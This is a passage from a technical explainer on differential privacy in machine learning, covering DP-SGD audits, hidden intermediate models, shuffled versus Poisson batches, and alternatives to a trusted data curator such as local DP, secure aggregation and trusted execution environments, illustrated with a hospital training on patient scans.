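Clipping stops any single record from making such a large change, so the construction spreads the change over a dataset of 10 billion identical records. Annamalai simulated the training 10,000 times in each test, half of them with the target record. When the stated ε was 1, 2, 4 or 10, the ε measured from the final weight alone matched it.

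This rules out any theorem that lowers ε for every loss function merely because the curator hides the intermediate steps. Annamalai leaves open whether such a theorem could hold for only the loss functions people actually use.

### How an audit sets a lower limit on ε

A privacy audit turns an attack's success rate into a lower limit on ε. Rearranging the earlier limit on the true positive rate gives

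ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with Maria's scan and 1,000 without it. The attack answers "member" for 200 models in the first group and 20 in the second, so the observed TPR is 20% and the observed FPR is 2%. Their ratio is 10, which suggests that ε is at least ln(10), or about 2.3. Allowing for chance, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true TPR is at least 17.5% and the true FPR at most 3.1%, which means ε is at least 1.7. If the hospital had stated ε = 1, the audit would have contradicted that claim, and audits have exposed software bugs in this way. But the result is consistent with a stated ε of 8, in which case the true value could be anywhere between 1.7 and 8.

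The number of runs limits what an audit can prove. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Adversary Instantiation* that 1,000 trials can never establish an ε above 5.60, even if the attack makes no mistakes.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, got much more information from each trial by using the fact that DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise. They estimated the procedure's whole trade-off curve from the observed error rates, then calculated ε from the curve. For the counts above, assuming a Gaussian curve raises the lower limit on ε from 1.7 to about 4 at δ = 10^-5. The older method needs to observe very rare events directly, whereas this one infers their rates from common events. In a worst-case test, it gave an accurate answer with 1,000 observations, while the older method needed 100 million. However, the result depends on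 the assumed shape of the curve.

### What each kind of access is worth

The 2021 audit by Nasr and colleagues gave attackers progressively more power over the same kind of training:

| What the attacker can do | Stated ε | Measured lower limit | Measured as a share of stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the final model about an ordinary record | 4 | 0.31 | 8% |
| Plant one record and read every intermediate model | 2 | 0.25 | 13% |
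| Change the planted record at every step as well | 2 | 0.37 | 19% |
| Insert crafted gradients and read every intermediate model | 1 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Choose the rest of the dataset too, and set the learning rate to zero | 4 | 3.6 | 90% |

The datasets and the stated ε vary between rows, so the last column is only a rough guide. The bottom row shows that the standard proof's privacy bound is nearly tight against the attacker it assumes. That attacker is unrealistic because the attack requires training at a learning rate of zero, which no hospital does.

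Seeing the intermediate models helped attackers surprisingly little by itself. An attacker who planted a record and saw only the final model did almost as well as the attacker in the second row. Attackers gained more from controlling what went into each step.

The figure of 0.31 also understates the strength of the first attack. The attack flagged 1.7% of members and 0.2% of non-members, and those rates alone would suggest an ε of about 2.1. Most of the difference between 2.1 and 0.31 comes from the statistical uncertainty from running 1,000 trials.

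The 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues removed the need for an artificial dataset. At every step, the auditor computes one noisy update with a crafted gradient and one without, then checks how strongly each points in the crafted direction. Each step supplies a pair of observations, so two training runs are enough. On ordinary datasets, the measured ε came close to the stated one. But this audit tests each step separately and combines the results by composition, which makes sense only for an attacker who sees every update. Some attackers in federated learning do, because participating devices receive intermediate models, but the hospital's clinics don't receive those models.

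Most hospitals could not afford a thousand training runs for an audit. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed an audit that needs only one. The auditor creates many test records, tosses a coin to decide whether to include each in the training data, and counts how many tosses the attacker guesses correctly. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) and *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) continue this line of work.

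### Crafted gradients seen only through the final weights

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, let the attacker craft gradients but hid every intermediate model. The attacker had to choose all of these gradients before training began. The simplest attack picked one weight at random, put the full clipping length C into it at every step, and checked how far it had moved by the end.

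When the crafted gradient went into all 250 steps, the measured ε matched the upper bound for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The crafted gradients add up to a shift of 250C under noise of √250 · σC, so the signal-to-noise ratio is √250/σ. An attacker who sees each step separately has 250 observations with a ratio of 1/σ each, which also combine to √250/σ. Hiding the steps therefore adds no privacy for a record that takes part in all of them. The attack works on large networks because other people's gradients barely change any single weight. In a network with only 68 weights, the attacker had to simulate the training first to find a weight that barely moved.

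Another test inserted the crafted gradient only at every 25th step of a run 25 times as long. The shift is the same as before, but five times as much noise accumulates. An attacker who sees every update can ignore the steps in between, while one who sees only the final weights cannot. The measured ε was clearly below the upper bound, but still much higher than the values from older attacks.

Cebere and colleagues then tested whether the attacker could close that gap by also choosing the loss function. They inserted one crafted gradient in the first step and designed the later gradients to preserve what it revealed, by pushing the weight as hard as possible in one direction if it was above a threshold and in the opposite direction if it was below. When the batch was large relative to the noise, these pushes overwhelmed the noise, and hiding the intermediate steps gave no extra privacy. When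 the batch was small, noise sometimes carried the weight across the threshold, and the measured ε fell. It settled at a positive value, whereas for a convex loss it would keep falling towards zero.

Cebere and colleagues tested batches of 1 to 16 over 25 steps. If the hospital's loss function had this extreme shape, its batches of 5,000 with σ = 1 would be well within the range where hiding the steps adds no privacy. They think it unlikely that one real training record could steer the other records' gradients this way.

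### A formula for the last weights

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, suggested estimating ε as if the loss were *linear*. Maria's gradient is then the same at every step and has no effect on anyone else's. The final weights reveal only how many batches her scan joined, hidden under all the noise from the run. With C = 1, the attacker has to tell apart

P = Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) and Q = N(0, σ²T),

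where T is the number of steps and q is the chance that her scan enters a batch. For the hospital, this gives an ε of about 0.32 after one pass, compared with 0.59 by the standard proof. After 100 passes it gives about 3.4, compared with 4.62.

For a linear loss these figures are a proper guarantee, but for a neural network they are only an estimate. To test it, Steinke and colleagues trained 512 image classifiers with a target record and 512 without it for each experiment. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model, on a set of conversations, using tokens absent from that set as the targets:

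| Model | Batch size | Standard ε | Linear estimate | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| Image classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Image classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

For Gemma 2, the standard ε more than tripled as the batch shrank, while the estimate, the measured leak and the quality of the models hardly changed. Steinke and colleagues conclude that large batches may not be necessary for better privacy, contrary to the usual advice. A curator who must publish a proven ε still has a reason to use them, because the standard proof gives a smaller ε for larger batches.

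Steinke and colleagues also looked for cases where the estimate is too low. In one three-step example, adding a simple quadratic penalty on the weights produced a true ε of at least 2.274, while the linear formula gives 2.222. More contrived penalties or datasets can store the whole history in the final weights, as Annamalai's loss function does, which raises the true ε to the standard one. They consider such cases unlikely in practice, but a privacy guarantee has to cover them.

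### Extra protection or weak attacks

The measured ε of 1.7 may be lower than the stated 8 because hiding the intermediate steps protects people more than anyone can yet prove, or because researchers have not found the best attack.

Past audits give good reason to suspect that the attacks are weak. In 2021, attackers who saw only the final model fell far short of the upper bound. Three years later, Cebere and colleagues reached it using only the final weights, for a record used at every training step. The attacks on Gemma 2 were also fairly crude, since Steinke and colleagues left the design of better test records for language models to future work.

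But the attacks that reached the bound inserted gradients directly, which an outsider normally cannot do. An ordinary scan does not produce a gradient of full length in the same direction at every step. Maria's scan would also enter only about one batch in 200, and the evidence that hiding the steps helps is strongest for records used only occasionally. The measured ε also stayed steady across batch sizes, which suggests that the standard proof overestimates how much small batches leak.

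Both explanations are probably partly right. For an ordinary patient in an ordinary network, some of the extra protection looks real. The linear estimate seems a more cautious way to gauge that protection than the measured ε, because a better attack could raise the measured value.

The hospital plans to start from a model that someone else trained on public images, and it should be careful about who supplies that model. Cebere and colleagues cite work by Feng and Tramèr on *privacy backdoors*, in which an attacker tampers with a network's design and starting weights so that a chosen record produces nearly the ideal gradient throughout training. If an attacker supplied the hospital's starting model, the attacks assumed in the crafted-gradient audits could become realistic, even though the attacker sees only the final weights. The standard ε would still hold, but a discount based on ordinary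 networks might not.

The hospital can therefore use the linear estimate to compare training plans, but it shouldn't add less noise because of that estimate or publish 3.4 instead of 4.62 as its ε.

### Publishing checkpoints, logs or later versions

After training, a curator may also decide to release the checkpoints saved along the way, which researchers often ask for. Publishing them leaves the hospital's stated ε of 4.62 unchanged but removes any extra protection that came from hiding them. An attacker who has the checkpoints from just before and just after a step can isolate that step's update, which is masked only by the noise added in that step. The estimate of 3.4 and an audit of the final model would no longer apply.

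Training logs need more care because the stated ε depends on keeping the make-up of each batch secret. Even a log that doesn't list the batches may contain the random seed that selected them. Suppose an attacker can work out from the seed that Maria's scan, if it was in the data, joined 100 of the 20,000 batches. If the attacker can also see the noisy updates, they have 100 separate observations of her gradient at σ = 1, and the bound on ε rises from 4.62 to about 97. If the same seed generated the noise, the attacker can subtract it, which removes the privacy guarantee.

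The privacy guarantee for releasing several versions of a model depends on how the hospital trains them. If it publishes the model after one pass, continues the same run to 100 passes and publishes it again, a single ε of 4.62 covers both versions. If it trains the second version from scratch, the total ε is at most 0.59 + 4.62 = 5.21 by composition.

Maria might ask the hospital to delete her scan after the first version is out. Later runs that leave her out add nothing to her privacy loss, but they can't undo the loss from the released version. If the hospital instead continues training the old model on everyone else's scans, the added noise may not remove her influence either. Cebere and colleagues point out that some methods for making models forget a record rely on the noise to do this. Because the measured privacy loss in their non-convex tests never fell to zero, they conclude that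 such methods cannot guarantee complete deletion from a neural network.

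## The view that the curator should not be trusted

Differential privacy (DP) limits what a model's published weights reveal about a patient's scan, but it does not protect the copy on the hospital's servers. Critics of the trusted-curator model argue that this puts the protection in the wrong place, because a thief who copies the file learns more than any attack on the model could reveal. NIST notes that distrust of the data collector is often a main reason for using DP.

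### Attacks that don't need the model

A hacker who copies scans from the hospital's server doesn't need the model to see Maria's scan, so an ε of 0.1 protects her no better than an ε of 100. The same is true of an insider, such as an engineer who opens individual scans to debug the training code and keeps copies.

A court can also demand the records. In January 2026, a federal judge affirmed orders that OpenAI give 20 million chat logs to the news organisations suing it (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant conversations instead. In March, a magistrate judge also told the company to produce 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Training ChatGPT with DP would have made no difference, because the plaintiffs wanted the logs,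 not the weights. Some curators can reduce this risk by deleting the data after training, but a hospital needs its files to treat patients.

Stolen intermediate results can be as revealing as stolen files. The guarantee covers noised checkpoints, but not the gradient of a single record. In logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of a patient's measurements, the gradient for one patient is that patient's measurements multiplied by a single number. If the model has a constant term, the gradient also contains that number, so a thief can divide by it to recover the measurements. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because it shrinks every part of the gradient by the same factor. The noise would help, but the hospital adds it only to the sum of the batch's gradients.

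The hospital itself might misuse the data. It could train a second model on the same patients without noise and sell it privately to an insurer. The first model's guarantee would still hold, but Maria's total privacy loss would no longer have a finite bound. Anyone using composition to calculate that total would have to know about the second model to include it.

The hospital could also lie about ε. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that noise makes a model less accurate, so a company that has promised DP to a regulator has a reason to cheat. It could weaken the clipping, add less noise than it declared, reuse the same noise at several steps, or apply DP to only some of them.

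An outside audit can expose some false privacy claims, but it can't establish that a claim is true. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who submits datasets to a training service and inspects the models that come back. It proves that a dishonest company could offer a service that trains privately on every dataset the auditor can construct, but drops the protection for anyone who holds a secret key. If secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, the auditor could not distinguish this service from an honest one with any practical number of queries.

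### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank, a charity, holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers and gives approved researchers access to it. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told the charity that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity found three listings. Murray (2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*) told Parliament that at least one appeared to contain data from all 500,000 volunteers. The records did not include names, addresses or contact details, and neither the charity nor Alibaba believes that anybody bought the data.

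UK Biobank (2026) reported in June that investigators had traced the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. Nobody had to hack the server. In one case, a postgraduate not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and in another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. According to the report, there was limited opportunity to verify these explanations independently.

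Since mid-2024, UK Biobank had required nearly all researchers to work on its cloud platform, to stop them from downloading individual records. They could still download the results of their analyses, and nobody checked whether those files contained records. UK Biobank closed the platform after the incident and said in June that it would stay closed until there was a system for checking outputs. Neither the closure nor the checks will recover the copies that researchers downloaded before 2024, when downloading was the normal way to work. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that vetting researchers before granting access is not enough and that oversight has to continue afterwards.

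The UK Biobank case is a fair test of the assumption that a well-meaning curator can keep its data secure, although the charity was not running private training and, unlike the hospital, shares individual records on purpose. If it had also published a DP model trained on the same volunteers' data, the model's privacy guarantee would still have held while their records were on sale.

### Noise added by each person

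Local DP removes the need to trust the curator by having each person randomise their own data before sending it. The oldest method is *randomised response*. Suppose a health agency wants to know how many of a million people have some condition. Each person's phone reports the true answer with probability

p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, p is 73.1%. A "yes" is then at most e times as likely from a person who has the condition as from one who doesn't, so a hacker, an insider or a court that obtains the reports learns little about anyone.

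The agency can still estimate the total. If 100,000 people have the condition, it should expect about 73,100 "yes" reports from them and 242,000 false ones from everybody else, for a total of 315,100. It subtracts the 268,900 it would expect if nobody had the condition, then divides by 2p − 1, or 0.462, which gives 100,000.

The trouble is the size of the random error. With n people, the standard error of the estimate is

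√(n · p(1 − p))/(2p − 1) = √(1,000,000 × 0.1966)/0.4621 ≈ 960.

A trusted curator would count the true answers and add Laplace noise of scale 1 to the total, giving a standard error of √2, or about 1.4. Both methods satisfy ε = 1 when one person's answer changes, but the local method's standard error is nearly 700 times as large.

An error of 960 hardly matters for a condition that affects 100,000 people, but it makes the estimate useless, and often negative, for one that affects 100. More data improves the local estimate only slowly, because its error grows with the square root of the number of people, while the central error stays at 1.4. The local method would need data from about 460 billion people to match the central method's relative precision on a million.

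Training makes the problem worse because each person has to hide an entire gradient. If 5,000 patients each add as much noise to their own gradient as the hospital would have added once to the sum, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum is √5,000, or about 71, times as large. According to NIST, the local model works only where the signal is very strong, and developers don't typically use it for machine learning. Apple used it to estimate emoji popularity, but the results were useful only for the most popular emojis.

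Apple's system also shows that local DP doesn't entirely remove the need for trust, because people still rely on whoever writes the software that adds the noise. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) reports what researchers found when they reverse-engineered that software. Each piece of data had an ε of 1 or 2, but the system could send enough pieces to reach a total ε of 16 a day across four uses. Under basic composition, that allows a total of 480 in a 30-day month.

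NIST also describes a compromise, the *shuffle model*, in which people add a little noise themselves and send their reports through intermediaries who shuffle the reports together. It needs less noise than local DP but more than the trusted-curator model, and it works only if the intermediaries don't collude with the curator.

### Secure aggregation with distributed noise

The collector needs only the sum of the gradients, so another approach is to hide everything else. In *secure aggregation*, each pair of phones agrees on a random mask. One phone adds the mask to its gradient and the other subtracts it. Each masked gradient looks random to the collector, but the masks cancel when the collector adds the masked gradients together.

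The sum still needs noise. Each of 5,000 phones can add a small share of it, with standard deviation σC/√5,000. The combined noise has standard deviation σC, the same as a trusted curator would have used, so in principle the model is as accurate as under central DP, although the server never sees an individual gradient.

In practice, phones lose their connection partway through a round, and their share of the noise is lost. The masks also require arithmetic on whole numbers. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) reports that models trained with distributed noise have been less accurate than models trained with central DP. NIST describes cryptographic methods that can compute almost any function on hidden inputs, but these usually run several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation.

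Fake participants are a more serious weakness, which *Confidential Federated Computations* calls a continuing major challenge. If the server operates 4,999 of the 5,000 phones, it can subtract their contributions and leave out their noise. Only Maria's own share of the noise, about 1.4% of the intended amount, then hides her gradient. If half the phones are fake, about 71% of the intended noise remains. A published ε for such a system therefore depends on an assumption about how many of the other participants are honest.

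Google used secure aggregation for the Gboard keyboard, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* describes it as an addition to DP that further limits what the server receives. The phones calculated the gradients, which limited the size of the model, and thousands of phones had to be available at the same time. A determined user could inspect the software on the phone but could not check what Google's servers ran.

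### Training inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs a program in encrypted memory, which the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It also provides *attestation*, in which the processor computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the loaded program and signs that hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A remote user can check the signature, compare the hash with that of a program they have read, and only then send data or a decryption key.

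The program inside a TEE can compute on exact records and add noise once, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with local DP. The main drawback is speed. Ge and colleagues estimate that training entirely inside a processor's TEE takes 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training on a graphics processor (GPU) for language models, and about 20 times as long for an image classifier. Some GPUs now have TEEs too, but only the newest, such as Nvidia's B200, support them fully. The previous generation slows down considerably because it has to encrypt everything that passes between the processor and the GPU, and older GPUs have no TEE.

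### Google's Gboard system

The most developed example is the system that Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, built to train language models for Gboard. Phones no longer calculate gradients. They upload their training data in encrypted form, and Google's servers do the rest inside TEEs made by AMD and Intel. It works as follows:

1. Google publishes an *access policy* in a public log. The policy contains the full training program, written in Python, and the hashes of the software that will run it.
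2. A phone downloads an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs. Before using the key, the phone checks that both the policy and the key service's software appear in the public log.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties the encrypted file to that policy and uploads it.
4. When training starts, the key service releases the decryption keys only to TEEs whose attestation matches the policy.
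5. A main TEE runs the program and shares out the work among others after checking their attestation. The program decides what leaves the TEE unencrypted, which for training is a model with noise already added.

Outsiders can read the program and confirm that it clips the data and adds the stated noise. They can also rebuild the software from its source code and check that the hashes match. Google can supply some settings while the program runs without publishing them, but an auditor can see from the code how the program uses them and whether the privacy guarantee still holds. The keys expire after a fixed time, though the key service enforces this only on a best-effort basis. If keys last 30 days and phones take six days to upload their data, Google has 24 days for training.

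The system must also handle crashes. Suppose the program releases a model every 10 rounds and the machine fails in round 206. If the operator could restart from round 150, the program would release the models for rounds 160 to 200 again with fresh noise, and anyone could average the two versions to remove some of the noise. The key service therefore records the latest release and allows a restart only from rounds 200 to 205.

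Collecting the data first also makes the training more private, because each phone's data is used in fewer rounds on average. In the old system, a Japanese model took 38 days to train, and only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed. Phones that were often online, or online at unpopular times, were more likely to take part. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. With 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each, the average was about 1.1 rounds per phone, compared with 2.3 in the old system.

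This matters because the noise has to hide everything that one phone contributes. Daly and colleagues compare the two systems on an English model after 5,000 rounds. In the old system, a phone could take part in up to eight rounds, as few as 561 rounds apart. The new system spread 11.8 million uploads evenly, so no phone took part more than three times, and each phone's turns were at least 1,822 rounds apart. For the same privacy budget, the old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, while the new one needed 5.16.

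Google then tested the English model on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. Daly and colleagues measure the privacy budget in zCDP, where a smaller ρ means less leakage. The new model had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. It did not meaningfully change how fast people typed or how often they corrected Gboard's suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

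The new model's budget is a third of the old one's, but its ε is more than half as large. The conversion used earlier for private selection simplifies to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)). At δ = 10^-10, the value Google used for its older Gboard models, this gives ε ≈ 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. This is a real improvement, but 4.7 is still well above the ε ≤ 1 that Ponomareva and colleagues call a strong guarantee.

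The models are also small, with at most 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger ones will need TEEs on GPUs and faster communication between machines. They tested only one configuration for each model, so better settings might improve the results. They suggest that the program could search for settings inside the TEE. That would let outsiders see how the search works, although the search would still need to count toward the privacy budget.

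The operator can't read the uploads but can see which of them each round uses. The stated privacy budget already allows for this, so the guarantee still holds, but Google can't claim, as the hospital does, the lower privacy loss that comes from keeping the make-up of each batch secret. Daly and colleagues propose shuffling the uploads in a way outsiders can verify, or having the program request more uploads than it needs and use only some of them.

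### How TEEs fail

The guarantee now depends on the hardware, and researchers have broken TEEs repeatedly. The most damaging attacks extract attestation keys, which let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine TEE. Phones would then release their data to a program that looks approved but isn't protected from its operator.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used physical access to the machine to break Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Their equipment used second-hand parts and cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server and a different kind of secret key from a protected program on an AMD server. Google's system relies on TDX and SEV-SNP.

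Neither company is likely to fix this soon. Intel has indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks.

That exclusion is awkward for anyone who uses a TEE to avoid trusting the curator. Chuang and colleagues observe that manufacturers design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator to keep intruders away from the machines, but many applications use TEEs to avoid having to trust the operator. Some deployments now verify that a processor is in a recognised data centre. This check helps against a stranger running a server at home, but not against the company that owns the data centre.

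Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports one that uses only software to extract the secret that attestation relies on in an earlier generation of AMD server processors. In *side-channel* attacks, the attacker infers what a program is doing from signs such as its timing or pattern of memory use.

An operator may also be able to misuse a TEE without breaking it. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that use TEEs to add up model updates from many participants. The operator controls what goes into the TEE and may be able to restart it from an earlier state. The operator can work out what one participant contributed by repeating a round with a slightly different set of participants and comparing the results.

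Google's restrictions on restarting defend against this kind of replay. DP also helps because the TEE adds all of the noise itself, so fake participants can't reduce it as they can in secure aggregation.

Because of these weaknesses, TEEs are a poor defence against a determined company that owns the machines, but they still make the uploads harder to read. An employee would have to tamper with a server or find an unpatched flaw before the keys expire, rather than just query a database. Someone who steals only the storage disks gets encrypted files.

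### Proving that the training was private

A hospital that has to keep its patients' files anyway could still use a *zero-knowledge proof* to convince a regulator that it trained its model as it claimed, without showing the data. But Ge and colleagues put the overhead at more than 1,000 times ordinary training time, even for models with only 10 million parameters.

Bell and colleagues reduced the computation needed for simpler models. Checking DP-SGD normally means repeating nearly all of its computation, because each step depends on a random batch and on the gradients for that batch. Their method instead solves a series of optimisation problems and adds noise to each solution. Checking that a solution is nearly optimal is much easier than finding it, so the regulator has to verify only one gradient per record, however long the training took. On a dataset about the size of MNIST, a standard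 collection of handwritten digits, this took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. The proof requires a convex loss, which rules out the hospital's neural network.

Ge and colleagues use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to make checking practical for neural networks. An ordinary GPU computes the gradients, while the TEE generates the noise, keeps the official copy of the model and recomputes a random 10% of the steps. On language models, this added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time. The TEE has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of catching a company that falsifies 50 steps, but only about a 65% chance if the company falsifies 10.

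Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a few false steps can achieve. Ge and colleagues tried several ways of steering training towards a model trained without privacy, and found that fewer than 50 false steps improved accuracy little or not at all and did not measurably increase leakage. With 120 false steps, the accuracy of an image classifier at ε = 8 rose from 72% to as high as 85%. They make no claim about attacks they didn't test, and an attack designed to leak one person's record might need fewer steps than one designed to improve accuracy.

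Even a perfect proof covers only the computation, so the choice of training data could undermine it. If the hospital entered every scan 50 times, it could truthfully prove ε = 1 for a single record, but group privacy would guarantee only ε = 50 for each scan. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) finds that Confidential-DPproof, a zero-knowledge system for DP-SGD, is vulnerable to forged training data. A proof also doesn't prevent a breach, since the hospital still has all the files.

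### The case for trusting the curator anyway

Defenders of the trusted-curator model reply that none of these alternatives gets rid of trust. They only transfer it, and usually at some cost. The table compares them using the count of a million people at ε = 1:

| Arrangement | Standard error | What a thief finds on the server | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted curator | 1.4 | Every record | The curator's honesty, competence and security |
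| Local DP | 960 | Randomised answers | The software on their own device |
| Secure aggregation with distributed noise | About 1.4 | Noisy totals | The device software, and enough of the other participants |
| TEE | 1.4 | Encrypted records | The chip's manufacturer, whoever guards the machines, and whoever checks the code |

Most Gboard users will never read a Python program in a public log, so they depend on experts to read it and notice any subtle error in the noise. A hospital can be sued or fined if it loses patients' files, but it is less clear who is responsible when a flaw in a processor exposes them. Defenders of the trusted curator can also point out that the alternatives are complicated, which gives an honest curator more opportunities to make mistakes.

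This reply is strongest for organisations that also need the raw data for something else. The hospital's doctors have to look at Maria's scan, so even if the hospital trained its model in a TEE, the scan would still be in its patient records, where a hacker or a dishonest employee could find it. The TEE would protect only the extra copy made for training, and the hospital might do more for its patients by spending the money on access controls.

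The case for trusting the curator is much weaker for a company like Google, which can provide a keyboard without reading what people type. Google would be collecting that text centrally only to train the model, so a trusted curator would create a new risk. The Gboard results are also evidence against the claim that protection from the curator must make the model worse, since the new system achieved a smaller ε than the old one with no loss of usability. So far, though, that holds only for small models from a company that could afford to build the system.

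Trusting a curator's security is also different from trusting its stated ε. A patient might reasonably believe that the hospital guards its files well and still want evidence that it added the noise it promised. At present, patients have only the hospital's word. The hospital could provide some of that evidence by publishing its training code and having a TEE certify the run, without changing where it keeps its data, though the certificate would be only as reliable as the hardware behind it.

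## Mistakes an honest curator can make

Patients have to trust the hospital's engineering as well as its honesty. The hospital could unknowingly publish an ε that is too low if its software draws batches in a way the privacy proof doesn't allow for, adds too little noise, or runs the data through a filter left out of the calculation. Training would still finish normally, and the model would, if anything, be more accurate than one trained with the claimed privacy.

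### Shuffled batches

The ε of 0.59 for one pass over the hospital's scans assumes Poisson sampling, which gives each scan an independent 0.5% chance of entering each batch. Batch sizes vary around 5,000, and a whole pass has a 37% chance of never using Maria's scan.

Most training software *shuffles* instead. It puts the scans in random order and cuts the list into 200 batches of 5,000, so her scan joins exactly one. This is faster, because the software can read the data in sequence and the hardware works best with batches of equal size. Many developers report the ε for Poisson sampling anyway. Abadi and colleagues did so in 2016 "for ease of analysis", and *DP-λCGD* (2026) still calls it a "common but undesirable practice".

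With shuffling, the other patients' scans can help an attacker find Maria's. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi et al., 2024) shows this with an extreme dataset in which her gradient is +1 and everyone else's is −1. Every batch of 5,000 without her scan sums to −5,000. Her batch sums to −4,998, or to −4,999 if a blank record replaces her scan. The attacker therefore looks for one batch that differs from the rest by 2 instead of 1. Poisson sampling avoids this problem because it selects each scan independently, so the other scans in a batch reveal nothing about whether hers is there.

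For a single pass of 10,000 batches with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10^-6, Chua and colleagues found that ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling. Keeping the data in a fixed order gives about 11.00, so shuffling added almost no protection.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the hospital's ε. After adding 5,000 to every batch total, the attacker has 200 numbers, each with noise of standard deviation 1. One has a mean of 2 if Maria's scan is in the data and 1 if it isn't. The other 199 have a mean of 0. Suppose the attacker answers "member" whenever the largest number exceeds 6.45. This happens 4.3 times in a million with her scan and 0.036 times in a million without it. At δ = 10^-6, ε must then be at least ln((4.3 − 1)/0.036), or about 4.5.

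*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to several passes. If the hospital shuffles once and keeps the same order for 100 passes, the paper's formula gives an ε of at least 96, compared with the 4.62 the hospital would have published.

The one-pass attack almost never outputs "member", so it threatens hardly anyone. The attack on 100 passes would nearly always be right, but only on a dataset where everyone else's gradient points the opposite way from Maria's, which doesn't happen with real scans. The hospital's promise would still be false, because the limit was supposed to hold for every dataset and every test.

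Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, checked how far this affects published work. They took 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image classifiers and language models, and simulated an attack on the extreme dataset for each. About two thirds leaked substantially more than the Poisson analysis allows. The table shows some of the largest gaps:

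| Dataset | Noise multiplier σ | Batches per pass | Stated ε | Measured lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 11 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 440 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (text) | 0.79 | 117 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 781 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

They also attacked real networks trained on ordinary images, at a stated ε of 1. An attacker who could set one gradient in every batch reached an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. An attacker who could set only the target's gradient never exceeded the stated ε, even with access to every intermediate model. A clinic that has only the final weights would therefore probably gain little from the hospital's shuffling.

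Some pipelines don't shuffle properly. If the data do not fit in memory, the software may shuffle only within a small buffer. It may also form the batches first and then shuffle only their order. At a stated ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 0.29 when the buffer held a tenth of the data, and 1.00 when the software shuffled only the order of the batches. They found the batch-order mistake in 2.6% of the public code files they searched, though those files were for training without privacy.

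### Ways to draw batches correctly

The obvious repair is to use Poisson sampling, but batches of varying size slow down much of the software and hardware. Chua and colleagues solve this with *truncated* Poisson sampling in *Scalable DP-SGD*. The software draws each batch as the proof requires. If the batch exceeds a fixed cap, the software drops records at random until it fits, and if the batch is too small, it adds blank records that have no effect on the gradient. The cap adds at most

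T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[a batch exceeds the cap]

to δ, where T is the number of steps. For the hospital's 20,000 steps at ε = 4.62, a cap of 5,500 would add about 3 × 10^-6, three times its whole δ. A cap of 5,600 would add less than 10^-9. The cap therefore needs some care, but it costs little computing time. On 46 million records of online advertising, models trained this way were about as accurate as models trained with shuffling and the same noise. Google used the method for VaultGemma.

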